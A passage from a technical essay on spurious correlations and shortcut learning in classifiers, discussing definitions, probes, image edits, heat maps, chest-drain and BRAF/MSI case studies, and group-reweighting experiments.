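Under the relevance criterion, only the pixels of the fish should count. Bell and Wang point out that this follows from the list of labels. ImageNet has no class for "angler" or "person", so "tench" is the only correct label for a photo that its owner might describe as a proud man with his catch. If ImageNet had an "angler" class, the hand holding the fish would be part of a core feature.

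People also use context, so banning every use of it seems too strict. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) make a more useful distinction in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They call a feature correlated if it often appears with a class without implying it, spurious if the classifier picks it up, and harmful if it is enough on its own to trigger the class. "Harmful" here refers to misclassification, not social harm. Their example is a bird feeder, which is visible in 15% of ImageNet's training images of hummingbirds. Classifiers labelled pictures of feeders without any bird as "hummingbird", and did the same for bees on a feeder. After looking through visualisations for all 1,000 classes, Neuhaus and colleagues identified 322 spurious features in 233 of them.

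By that standard, a hand may make "tench" a little more likely, but it is a fault if a hand leads the classifier to predict "tench" when there is no fish. Neuhaus and colleagues, however, use "spurious" for something a classifier does, whereas an attribute in a group definition has to be named before training. Whether a given model has learned to use that attribute has to be tested separately.

When the label in CelebA is hair colour, gender is irrelevant because changing a person's gender while leaving the hair alone would not change the correct label. But blond hair is far more common among the women in the dataset than among the men, and a similar difference would probably appear in other celebrity photographs gathered the same way. Generalisability alone therefore gives only a weak reason to call gender spurious.

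Researchers who call gender a spurious attribute because of harm could be applying either of two rules. One forbids any use of a protected attribute, so using gender breaks it whatever the consequences. The other depends on the consequences, and Bell and Wang think the correlation between gender and blond hair is unlikely to cause much representational harm. The classifier does make more errors on some groups than on others, but how much that matters depends on its use. Mislabelling blond men matters more in a tool that searches for missing people than in one that sorts party photographs.

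Negation words are the hardest of these cases. In MultiNLI they correlate with the label "contradiction". *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) says that this kind of correlation appears in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. That makes it spurious by the standard of generalisability, yet nobody can do the task without paying attention to negation. Joshi and colleagues pair a sentence about a differential that compounds to a hefty sum with "The differential will not grow". Without the "not", the contradiction disappears. The word has a high probability of necessity (PN) for the label but a low probability of sufficiency (PS).

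They used one feature of each kind to test how this difference affects training. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks added to sentences, and the necessary one was lexical overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. For each feature, they balanced the labels, trained RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, on examples from one group, and tested it on the other. With the exclamation marks, accuracy was about the same in both groups. A model trained on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, even though overlap did not predict the label in the training data. The two groups probably require different knowledge, such as synonyms in one and facts about the world in the other.

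Joshi and colleagues also removed each feature from the model's internal representation by repeatedly finding the direction that encoded it and projecting that direction out. Accuracy on the minority group fell sharply when they removed overlap and hardly changed when they removed the punctuation. Using a necessary feature alone is therefore a mistake, but removing it makes the model worse.

Eisenstein explains why correlation can't tell the two kinds apart. He starts from a proposal by Gardner and colleagues that every correlation between a single word and a label in a language task is spurious. In his toy restaurant reviews, half are about pizza and half about sushi, and a number $\alpha$ sets how far the writers favour pizza:

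$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{pizza}) = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, 90% of the pizza reviews are positive, even though changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a review doesn't change its sentiment. A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose half the positive reviews say that the food "is delicious" and half that it "isn't disappointing", while half the negative ones say "is disappointing" and half "isn't delicious". Neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the label by itself, but changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein adds that the correlational and causal criteria both treat the negation and the adjective alike in this model, so a researcher needs some further reason to single out negation as suspicious.

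Whether habitat is spurious depends on the task. Waterbirds do spend more time on water, so the correlation between habitat and bird type exists outside the dataset. Steinmann and colleagues call such correlations world-induced and distinguish them from sampling-induced ones, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on pictures of waterbirds. Habitat is still spurious if the task is to classify birds by their appearance, but if the task is to classify them by where they live, habitat is the relevant feature and the bird's shape is spurious.

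A birdwatcher who sees a distant silhouette on a lake will sensibly use the lake to help identify the bird, and a classifier that ignores the background will make more mistakes on ordinary photographs. But an ecologist who wants to know whether waterbirds are leaving their wetlands needs a classifier that can recognize them elsewhere.

### A definition that needs a second distribution

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of the 2024 survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues, contains one of the field's few formal definitions of a spurious correlation. In the September 2025 version, each training example has a spurious attribute that is "non-predictive" of its label. A spurious correlation is the association between this attribute and the label, where one attribute value can occur with several classes.

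Taken literally, the definition contradicts itself, because an attribute associated with the label does help to predict it. In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds appear in 23.2% of all images, but in 85.2% of those with water backgrounds and 1.6% of those with land backgrounds. The survey relies on this when it explains that a network picks up the attribute during training because the attribute is more immediately predictive of the label than the core features are.

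Steinmann and colleagues had already criticised the 2024 wording for another reason. They argue that a spurious correlation can be perfect, and that its strength shouldn't decide whether it is spurious. Examples are the signature that appears only on waterbirds and the position of the stars and moons in the toy dataset of Geirhos and colleagues. Requiring each attribute value to occur with several classes excludes these cases, although they are among the most dangerous.

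The contradiction goes away if "non-predictive" refers to a different distribution from the training data. Call it the reference distribution, $P_{\text{ref}}$. An attribute is then spurious if

$$P_{\text{train}}(y \mid a) \neq P_{\text{train}}(y) \quad \text{but} \quad P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid a) = P_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The Waterbirds test set can serve as the reference. It splits each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds, so 22.2% of the images on either background show waterbirds. A perfect correlation in training is not a problem, because the second condition concerns the reference data.

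Not every test set can serve as the reference for judging whether an attribute is spurious. In the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, colour agreed with the label in only 10% of the test images. Colour was still highly predictive there, because reversing the colour rule would give the right label 90% of the time. The reference has to be a set of digits with colours assigned at random, not the test set used to score the networks.

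The second condition would be too broad if it required only that the link between attribute and label differ between the two distributions. If pneumonia is rarer in the reference population, a shadow on the lung is weaker evidence of pneumonia there than in the training data, but that doesn't make the shadow spurious.

The repaired definition still treats negation words and backgrounds alike, since an attribute can be uninformative by itself and matter a great deal in combination, as in Eisenstein's balanced reviews. To justify a model that ignores the attribute altogether, one needs a stronger condition:

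$$P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{core}}, a) = P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{core}})$$

Here $x_{\text{core}}$ stands for the features the model is supposed to use. The condition is that the attribute adds no information about the label once those features are known. It holds for the background in the balanced Waterbirds images and for randomly assigned colours. It fails for negation, because the rest of a sentence pair doesn't determine the label.

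Choosing a reference distribution makes explicit a judgement that was implicit in the word "spurious". When sampling creates the correlation, as with the photographer's signature, the world outside the dataset is a natural reference. That reference doesn't remove the correlation with habitat, because waterbirds are found mostly on water there too. A distribution in which waterbirds appear as often in forests as on water matches no real place. Someone has to construct it, on the grounds that the classifier ought to judge the bird and not its background.

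### What the choice means for the groups

Swapping the label and the attribute in the Waterbirds training set, so that the background is the label and the type of bird is the attribute, leaves the four groups and their sizes unchanged. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are still the minority groups. A classifier that uses only the background scores 0% on both minority groups in the original task, but 100% on all four groups in the swapped task. Since the group sizes are the same in both tasks, they can't determine which property is the core feature.

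Once the label is fixed, the data can help identify the spurious attribute. In Waterbirds, for example, the bird matches the label almost always and the background 95% of the time. But trusting the better predictor would mean choosing colour over shape in the coloured digits, and it gives no answer when two features match the label equally well. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without domain knowledge, and the hard cases above support this.

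The standard a developer adopts also affects which attribute they cross with the label. A developer building a comment filter who worries about harm will record the identities each comment mentions, as in CivilComments. One who worries about generalisability may care more about which website a comment came from, and the two groupings can have different worst groups.

Whether the model needs the attribute also affects what to do with the groups. Group DRO lets a model use the attribute and penalises the model only when some group has a high loss. It therefore suits negation words, which the model has to use, at least as well as it suits backgrounds. Removing the attribute from the model's features suits only backgrounds. Joshi and colleagues' overlap experiment suggests that when the attribute is necessary, a gap between groups may remain even after balanced training, because the minority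 group can contain harder sentences.

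## Saying which shortcut a model has learned

Calling an attribute spurious is a judgement about the task. Whether a given network relies on that attribute is a separate question of fact, which researchers often settle from group scores alone:

1. The network does worse on some groups than on others.
2. Those groups differ in attribute $a$.
3. Therefore the network relies on $a$.

The gap in step 1 may come from chance or from wrong labels in the test set, not from the network.

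Step 2 is usually true, but groups that differ in $a$ often differ in other ways too. A photographer on a beach may stand further from a cow than one in a field, which makes the cow look smaller. A network that is less accurate on small cows would then do worse on beach cows even if it did not use the sand. The pasted backgrounds in Waterbirds reduce this problem, but a lake still differs from a forest in colour, brightness and texture as well as in the presence of water.

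The conclusion doesn't follow even when $a$ is the only difference, because one value of $a$ may make the task harder. A grey gull is hard to see against grey water, whatever the network has learned. Crossed groups help distinguish the two explanations. If water scenes were simply harder, the network would score lower on both kinds of bird over water. A network that uses the background scores lower on landbirds over water and on waterbirds over land. This pattern is good evidence against a simple difference in difficulty, but it can't show whether the network uses the background or another property that changes with it.

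### Two rules with the same scores

Take two rules for classifying the Waterbirds images. One answers "waterbird" whenever the picture contains water. The other answers "waterbird" whenever most of the pixels in the lower half are blue. Suppose that every water scene in the dataset has a blue lower half and no forest scene does. (Real lakes vary more than this.) The rules then give the same answer on every training image, and both have the familiar scores of a background-only rule, 95% overall and 0% on the two minority groups. They differ only on new kinds of image:

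| New image | Correct label | "Water present" | "Lower half blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow beside a muddy brown river | landbird | waterbird (wrong) | landbird (right) |
| robin on snow in blue evening light | landbird | landbird (right) | waterbird (wrong) |
| duck on a pond covered in green weed | waterbird | waterbird (right) | landbird (wrong) |
| duck on a blue tarpaulin | waterbird | landbird (wrong) | waterbird (right) |

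These rules agree on every example in every group, so no statistic computed from the groups can distinguish them. A third rule, "no trees", also fits the data because all the land scenes in Waterbirds are forests, but it would classify a sparrow in a desert as a waterbird.

A developer who says that the network relies on the background is right in all three cases, but can't predict from this what the network will do at the muddy river. People use "background" to mean whatever lies behind the thing they are looking at, and a network need not have any feature that corresponds to it. It may respond to a combination of blueness, horizontal ripples and the absence of tree trunks, with a different weight on each.

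The difference may not matter for retraining. If half of the landbirds and half of the waterbirds appear on water, all three rules are right half the time, so any method that balances the groups discourages all three. The difference does matter for predicting where an existing network will fail.

### Decodable: the probe

Saying that a network "has learned the background" can mean at least three things. The background may be decodable, meaning that its value can be recovered from the network's activations. It may be used, meaning that the output changes when only the background changes. Or it may be responsible for the failures being investigated, meaning that the performance gap between groups would close if the background no longer differed between them.

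A probe tests whether an attribute is decodable. It is a new classifier, usually linear, trained as in last-layer retraining, except that it predicts the attribute instead of the class label and can take its features from any layer.

Probes have supported some alarming conclusions. An earlier study of medical scans had found that a probe could recover patients' self-reported race from networks trained only to detect disease, and concluded that such networks were likely to use race in their decisions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, object that this doesn't follow, and they argue the point with coloured shapes. Suppose a network sorts pictures by colour, and its last layer receives one number for colour and one for shape:

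$$f(x) = w_1\, x_{\text{colour}} + w_2\, x_{\text{shape}}, \qquad w_2 = 0$$

A probe recovers the shape with 100% accuracy, even though shape has no effect on the model's output. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is a necessary but not sufficient condition for the model using a feature. They compare probing to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

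A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the network's training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, notes that a probe may detect something that only correlates with its target, such as word frequency when the target is part of speech, and that a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. As baselines, Glocker and colleagues also fitted probes to a network with random, untrained weights and to one trained on ordinary photographs. If probes predict race or sex equally well from those networks, training on disease labels did not put that information there.

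The ERM networks that Izmailov and colleagues studied encoded the core feature well enough for a new last layer to use it, even though the networks' original outputs neglected it. Sreekumar and Boddeti found something similar in synthetic data with two correlated labels. When the task was easy, the features for one label depended strongly on those for the other, but this did not make the network fail when the researchers broke the correlation.

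In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared probes with direct interventions in a vision transformer. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and passes a list of numbers for each patch through a series of layers. An extra list, called the CLS token, gathers information from the patches and produces the answer. Huang and Chang trained the network to count between one and ten black rectangles, which it did perfectly. They then ran it on an image with two rectangles and an image with one, copied the numbers for one patch from the first run into the second, and checked whether the answer changed from "one" to "two".

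In the middle layers, copying the patch for an object present in both images changed the answer, although a probe could read the count only imprecisely there. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from that patch with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the patch had no effect. Probe accuracy on the CLS token reached 90% by the middle layers, but the token affected the answer only in the last layers.

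These experiments limit the claim that a successful probe is necessary. The claim is safest for the features that feed the last layer, because the output depends on nothing else. Later layers can still combine signals from earlier layers that a linear probe would miss. The experiments covered only one network, a synthetic task and 20 pairs of images, but other work also supports the finding that decodable information need not affect a network's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes "amnesic probing", in which researchers delete the information a probe has found and measure the change in the network's behaviour. The probe's performance was a poor guide to the size of that change.

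### Used: the edited image

To test whether a network uses an attribute, a researcher can change the attribute in the input and compare the outputs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this into a score. They take a cue $c$, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, and the class $j$ that it accompanied in training. Among images without the cue that the network does not already assign to class $j$, they count how often adding the cue moves the answer to $j$:

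$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x_{+c}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $x_{+c}$ is the image with the cue added. A network counted as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class tested.

Editing an image can distinguish between shortcuts that group scores can't. For example, recolouring a lake brown changes the answer of a model that relies on blue pixels, but not of one that relies on water. However, someone has to think of that edit. Replacing the whole lake with a forest, the obvious test for reliance on background, changes both models' answers, so it doesn't show which shortcut a model has learned.

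Adebayo and colleagues could make exact edits because they had designed the cues. A realistic edit to a medical image is harder to control. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes software that adds a finding, such as a lung mass, to a real chest X-ray in response to a text prompt. Two radiologists, one still in training, judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six findings that the researchers kept, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of cases. Cooke and colleagues then edited X-rays of patients with no recorded disease and ran four existing diagnostic models on the edited images.

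Adding one finding also raised the models' predictions for other findings that had not been requested. Ark+ relied on such cues least, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues infer that the models treat any sign of illness as evidence of every illness.

The edits often added findings that the prompt hadn't named. An enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for which the prompt had named some other condition, and in 92% when the prompt was for fluid in the lungs, so a model that raised its prediction of an enlarged heart after such an edit was often right. This can't easily explain why adding fluid raised the prediction of a hernia, so there is still evidence that models rely to some extent on one finding to predict another, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Cooke and colleagues also warn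 that edits may leave traces that a network can detect but radiologists can't see. When they trained a new model partly on edited images, each with a single added finding, it tended to underpredict one finding when another was present. It had probably learned that findings rarely occur together, which was true only of the edited images.

### Heat maps

When researchers don't know which edit to make, they often use heat maps, which colour each pixel or region of an image by its estimated influence on the output. A good heat map would highlight the lower part of the picture for both Waterbirds rules, but it wouldn't show whether the water, the colour or the texture there affected the answer.

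Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps on networks whose shortcuts they knew. In each of three datasets (hand X-rays sorted by age group, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds), they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class. They scored each heat map by its similarity to an ideal one that marked only the planted cue, with random images scoring near 0 and identical ones scoring 1. For networks that relied on the tag in the hand X-rays, four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. When they added tags to the inputs of a normal network, which ignored them, the heat maps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. The maps marked the tag, a conspicuous object, to a considerable extent whether or not the network used it.

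The heat maps did not reliably reveal reliance on the blur. They also helped little when the researchers gave the networks only images without the cue, which is the situation of a developer who doesn't know what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with heat maps. The median with heat maps stayed at 3 when people were warned about possible cues. The median fell to 2, a clear rejection, only for people who had the warning and a method that measures the network's sensitivity to a named concept, such as "stripes".

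These experiments used image networks and methods from 2022. The same weaknesses persisted in December 2025, when *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) noted that most heat-map analyses are still qualitative, examine one image at a time and assume a cue that people can see. The paper's own method ranks image regions by their average importance over a whole dataset, then compares the network's ranking with those of two reference networks, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the sensitive attribute. This avoids relying on a few striking pictures, but it requires images labelled with the attribute.

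### Responsible: the chest drains

A network can rely on an attribute with little change in accuracy, so standard evaluations may miss the shortcut. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports one such case. Attributing a gap between groups to an attribute requires stratified evaluation, which means scoring the network separately for each value of the attribute, or on a test set where the attribute is equally common in the groups being compared.

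The reasoning is clearest for one disease and two sexes. Among patients of sex $s$ who have the disease, the share that the network detects is

$$\mathrm{acc}_s = \sum_a P(a \mid s)\; \mathrm{acc}_{s,a}$$

where $P(a \mid s)$ is the share of those patients with attribute value $a$. Suppose a network detects 90% of collapsed lungs when the X-ray shows a chest drain and 60% when it doesn't, for men and women alike. If 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women have a drain, it detects 74.9% of the men's cases and 72.8% of the women's. The gap of two points comes entirely from the drains.

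Those two drain rates are real and come from a study that first examined a different possible cause. Networks that read chest X-rays often do better on one sex than the other, and some researchers had proposed that breast tissue obscures the lungs. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues tested this in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023), using two public collections, the NIH's and CheXpert. They used one X-ray per patient, because some patients had more than a hundred, and trained separate networks on men only, on women only and on equal numbers of both.

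For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in the NIH data, the networks did better on men even when all the training patients were women. In CheXpert, they did better on women. If anatomy caused the gap, it should have favoured the same sex in both. Weng and colleagues also cut off the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts, and the gap remained. They then trained on each collection and tested on the other. Large gaps appeared only on the NIH test images, regardless of which collection was used for training, so the network alone could not explain the gap. Weng and colleagues concluded that some unknown property of the datasets was involved.

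Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found a likely candidate. They clustered the X-rays by the network's own features and compared the clusters on which it did best and worst. Earlier research had already linked drains to pneumothorax predictions, and existing annotations recorded the presence of a drain for 3,543 NIH patients with the disease and for 972 CheXpert patients with and without it. The network was more confident of pneumothorax when a drain was present, in both collections, for both sexes, and whether or not the patient had the disease. (Their description of the drain rates in the worst clusters runs the opposite way, which looks like a slip in the wording.)

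They then measured AUC separately for men and women on CheXpert over ten random splits of the data. The AUCs differed significantly with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001), but not when they made drains equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1).

The drain rates also fit the reversal that had puzzled Weng and colleagues. In the NIH data, more of the men with pneumothorax had drains, which would help a drain-reading network detect the disease in men. In CheXpert, the rates among patients with pneumothorax were almost equal (50.5% of men and 50.2% of women), but among patients without it, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had drains, so the cue would cause more false alarms for men. The NIH annotations cover only patients with the disease, so the explanation for that dataset is less complete.

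This is good evidence that drains account for much of the gap between the sexes, though a non-significant difference doesn't prove there is none. Other illnesses also differed between the best and worst clusters, and Olesen and colleagues did not test them separately. The evidence that the model uses drains is less direct than a test on edited images would give, because patients with drains may differ in other visible ways, such as having had a larger collapse, which is easier to see.

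Making chest drains equally common in men and women also leaves them as good a cue for a collapsed lung as before. A network could have identical scores for men and women on such a test set and still miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not yet been treated, for whom detection matters most. Dividing patients by sex exposed a problem here, but the cause was the drains, which were not used to define the groups.

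Olesen and colleagues also examined atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Looking through the best and worst clusters, they noticed ECG wires, which connect a patient to a heart monitor. They labelled 100 images from each cluster themselves:

| Patients | Wires in the best cluster | Wires in the worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| with atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

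The network did well when wires accompanied the disease and badly when they didn't, as expected if it had learned wires as a shortcut. But Olesen and colleagues did not run a sex-balanced test for wires, so their suggestion that wires explain the gap between men and women for atelectasis remains a hypothesis. The table also doesn't establish that the network uses the wires themselves. Patients on heart monitors are often in bed, where staff X-ray them lying down with a portable machine. Any of these circumstances could change the image in ways that the network uses, and the wires may just be the easiest sign for a person to see.

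### BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability

The attribute in the pathology case is a property of the tumour itself. Pathologists routinely examine stained slices of tumour under a microscope. Sequencing the tumour's genes costs more, so researchers train networks to predict mutations from images of the slides. One target in bowel cancer is a mutation in the gene BRAF. It often occurs with microsatellite instability (MSI), a state in which faulty DNA repair lets errors build up in short, repetitive stretches of DNA. MSI tumours often look distinctive, with many immune cells and pools of mucus.

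Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, argue that such dependencies prevent networks from isolating the effect of a single biomarker. According to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026), they analysed 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer. They contrasted an ideal model, which would predict a biomarker only from its own effects on the tissue, with a confounded one that also uses tumour grade or other mutations. When they scored models within subgroups defined by these related factors, accuracy often dropped substantially. For BRAF, the models combined the mutation's signal with that of MSI.

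Some arithmetic shows how far MSI could carry a network. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and that 75 of those 150 and 40 of the other 850 have a BRAF mutation. A rule that scores tumours only by whether they have MSI flags 65% of the mutated tumours and 8% of the rest. For a yes/no score the AUC is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + 0.65 - 0.08) \approx 0.78$$

But among tumours with MSI, and among those without it, the rule gives every tumour the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 in each group. It adds no information about BRAF beyond MSI status.

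Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) divided real tumours this way in *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*. They trained one network on 731 patients to predict many genetic alterations and tested it on 645 patients from other cohorts. Its AUC was 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF. They then divided the test patients by BRAF and MSI status into four groups, which are the crossed groups $(y, a)$ with the mutation as the label. The BRAF scores were misleadingly high for tumours with MSI and no mutation, and misleadingly low for mutated tumours without MSI. Among tumours without MSI, the AUC for genes such as BRAF was only 0.60 to 0.70. This is still better than the MSI-only rule could do, so the network had probably also learned something specific to the mutation.

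Leaving MSI out of the training targets barely changed the AUC for BRAF, which went from 0.83 to 0.82 in one test cohort and from 0.77 to 0.76 in the other. The visible features of MSI are in the slides whether or not anyone labels it, and the BRAF labels are enough for a network to learn to use them.

The heat maps in this study helped rule out one shortcut. Many slides carried pathologists' pen marks, and the maps rarely highlighted them. But for a tumour with MSI and no BRAF mutation, the maps for the MSI and BRAF predictions marked similar areas with similar scores. A pathologist would agree that those areas mattered for MSI, and nothing in the maps shows that the network was wrong to predict a BRAF mutation from them.

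Gustav and colleagues describe much the same behaviour as Dawood and colleagues but judge it differently. Dawood and colleagues consider the signal confounded, whereas Gustav and colleagues call the look of MSI "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder". Biological evidence partly supports the second view. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* explains that a common BRAF mutation often drives a pathway in which chemical tags switch off many genes. If one of these is a DNA repair gene, MSI follows. The look of MSI can therefore be a late effect of the mutation, and a network that uses it relies on a real causal chain, although MSI can have other causes.

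The argument for calling it a shortcut depends on how the prediction will be used. Doctors choose different treatments for MSI and for BRAF mutations. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes Dawood and colleagues' warning that a model that can't separate the two would misguide that choice, however high its overall AUC. Separating the two seems a better standard than overall AUC for a doctor deciding about one patient. The correlation is still useful for choosing which patients to send for sequencing first, a use Dawood and colleagues accept with caution.

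The drop within subgroups shows that a network's overall score depends partly on something correlated with MSI, but not that a better network was possible. Even the best possible predictor from the slides would use MSI, because MSI raises the odds of a BRAF mutation, so that predictor's AUC could also fall within subgroups. The AUC of Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network also fell when they scored each hospital separately.

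A comparison with tumour grade, which pathologists already assign by eye, has a similar weakness. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* reports that in some tasks the networks reached just over 80% accuracy, against about 75% from grade alone. The small gain is a strong argument that the networks may not be worth the cost of deploying them, but it is weaker evidence that they rely on grade, because two predictors can have similar accuracy and be right about different patients. Accuracy also declined within each grade, which is more direct evidence.

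Subgroup scores also depend on having enough patients in the rare combinations. Gustav and colleagues' test data contained 39 tumours with a BRAF mutation and no MSI. The equivalent counts for ZNRF3 and BMPR2, two other genes whose mutations accompany MSI, were nine and three.

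## When the chosen groups do not match the shortcut

In the chest X-rays that Olesen and colleagues studied, the performance gap between men and women came largely from chest drains. A developer who saw only the gap would probably have grouped the patients by sex and trained the model to do better on the lower-scoring sex. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this response in an experiment modelled on the case.

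Each example has a class label $y$, a spurious attribute $a$ and a bystander attribute $s$, which doesn't predict the label. All three are binary, with both values equally common. In training, $a$ matches the label in 95% of the examples with $s = 0$ and in 80% of those with $s = 1$, or 87.5% overall. In the test data, all eight combinations of $y$, $a$ and $s$ are equally common, so neither attribute helps predict the label.

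Alloula and colleagues adjusted four existing datasets to fit these proportions by recolouring images and selecting examples. The last two columns give the accuracy gap of a network trained with ERM, measured on validation data with the same skew as the training data.

| Data | Class label $y$ | Spurious attribute $a$ | Bystander $s$ | Gap by $a$ | Gap by $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | even or odd | black or white background | red or green digit | 1.4 points | 5.2 points |
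| CheXpert X-rays | fluid around the lungs | pacemaker | sex | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| CelebA faces | blond hair | gender | smiling | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Civil Comments | toxic | mentions gender | mentions religion | 1.6 | 9.5 |

In all four, the accuracy gap between values of $s$ is larger than the gap between values of $a$, even though $a$ is the cause. A classifier that used only $a$ would be 95% accurate where $s = 0$ and 80% accurate where $s = 1$, a gap of 15 points. Its accuracy would be 87.5% for both values of $a$, so dividing the data by $a$ alone would show no gap.

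On the balanced test data, ERM's overall accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.8% on the digits, from 89.8% to 65.9% on the X-rays, from 88.6% to 72.6% on the comments and from 95.4% to 86.5% on the faces. The gap by $s$ was 19.4 points on the digits, 5.2 on the X-rays and under one point on the faces and comments. Alloula and colleagues describe this gap as pronounced on the test data too, but that is true only of the digits and, to some extent, the X-rays.

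### Training on the visible gap

Alloula and colleagues then trained 306 models, combining different groupings with four methods. Group DRO and equal sampling of the groups change how much each group counts in training. Domain-independent learning gives each group its own final classifier, and conditional fair representation learning (CFair) pushes the network towards features that are similar across groups. Each result is an average over three random seeds.

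The choice of grouping could raise the AUC on the test data by more than 0.07 over ERM or lower it by up to 0.08. Grouping by $s$ lowered it in 10 of the 16 combinations of dataset and method. (*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* reports no effect in "the remaining 4", which leaves two unaccounted for.)

Grouping by $s$ didn't help even the groups defined by $s$. The table gives the lower of the accuracies for $s = 0$ and $s = 1$, averaged over the four datasets and the two reweighting methods.

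| Grouping used in training | Worst accuracy across $s$ | Gap across $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| none (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| $s$ | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| $(y, s)$ | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| $y$ | 69.6% | 7.7 |
| $a$ | 69.6% | 7.4 |
| four random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| $(y, a)$ | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| $a$ matches $y$, or doesn't | 77.2% | 4.0 |
| $(y, a, s)$ | 79.2% | 2.0 |

The standard deviations of these accuracies are about two points, so the drop from 70.5% to 69.4% is weak evidence of harm. Grouping by $s$ did about as badly as grouping at random. Alloula and colleagues suspect that the methods themselves are slightly worse than ERM when the grouping is uninformative. The gain from grouping by $(y, a)$ is much larger than the noise, and it improves accuracy across $s$ even though $s$ was not used in training. Alloula and colleagues still recommend evaluating by $s$ if a developer cares about disparities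 across $s$.

### How close reweighting comes to balance

Alloula and colleagues explain these results by how closely reweighting under each grouping can make the training data resemble the balanced test data. Reweighting gives every example in a group the same factor, so it can't change the proportions inside a group. Grouping by $s$ gives one group where $a$ matches the label in 95% of examples and another where it matches in 80%. Any weighting of the two groups therefore gives a match rate between 80% and 95%, so it can't reach the balanced rate of 50%.

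Their measure can be worked out by hand. The two labels are symmetric, so the eight combinations reduce to four kinds of example, each of which makes up 25% of the balanced data:

| Kind of example | Training data | Equal weight on the $s$ groups | Equal weight on the $(y, a)$ groups | Equal weight on all eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 0$, $a$ matches $y$ | 47.5% | 47.5% | 27.1% | 25% |
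| $s = 0$, $a$ doesn't match | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 25% |
| $s = 1$, $a$ matches $y$ | 40.0% | 40.0% | 22.9% | 25% |
| $s = 1$, $a$ doesn't match | 10.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 25% |

For the $(y, a)$ column, the examples where $a$ matches the label must add up to 50% after reweighting. Before reweighting they made up 87.5%, including 47.5 percentage points with $s = 0$, so the matching examples with $s = 0$ end up with $50\% \times 47.5/87.5 = 27.1\%$. The other entries are calculated in the same way.

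The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. If $U$ is the balanced distribution and $Q$ the reweighted one, with shares $q_k$ for the four kinds, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{1}{4} \ln \frac{0.25}{q_k}$$

For the training data this gives

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.475} + \ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.025} + \ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.4} + \ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.1}\right) = \tfrac{1}{4}(-0.642 + 2.303 - 0.470 + 0.916) = 0.527$$

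and with equal weight on the $(y, a)$ groups

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(-0.082 + 0.916 + 0.090 - 0.470) = 0.113$$

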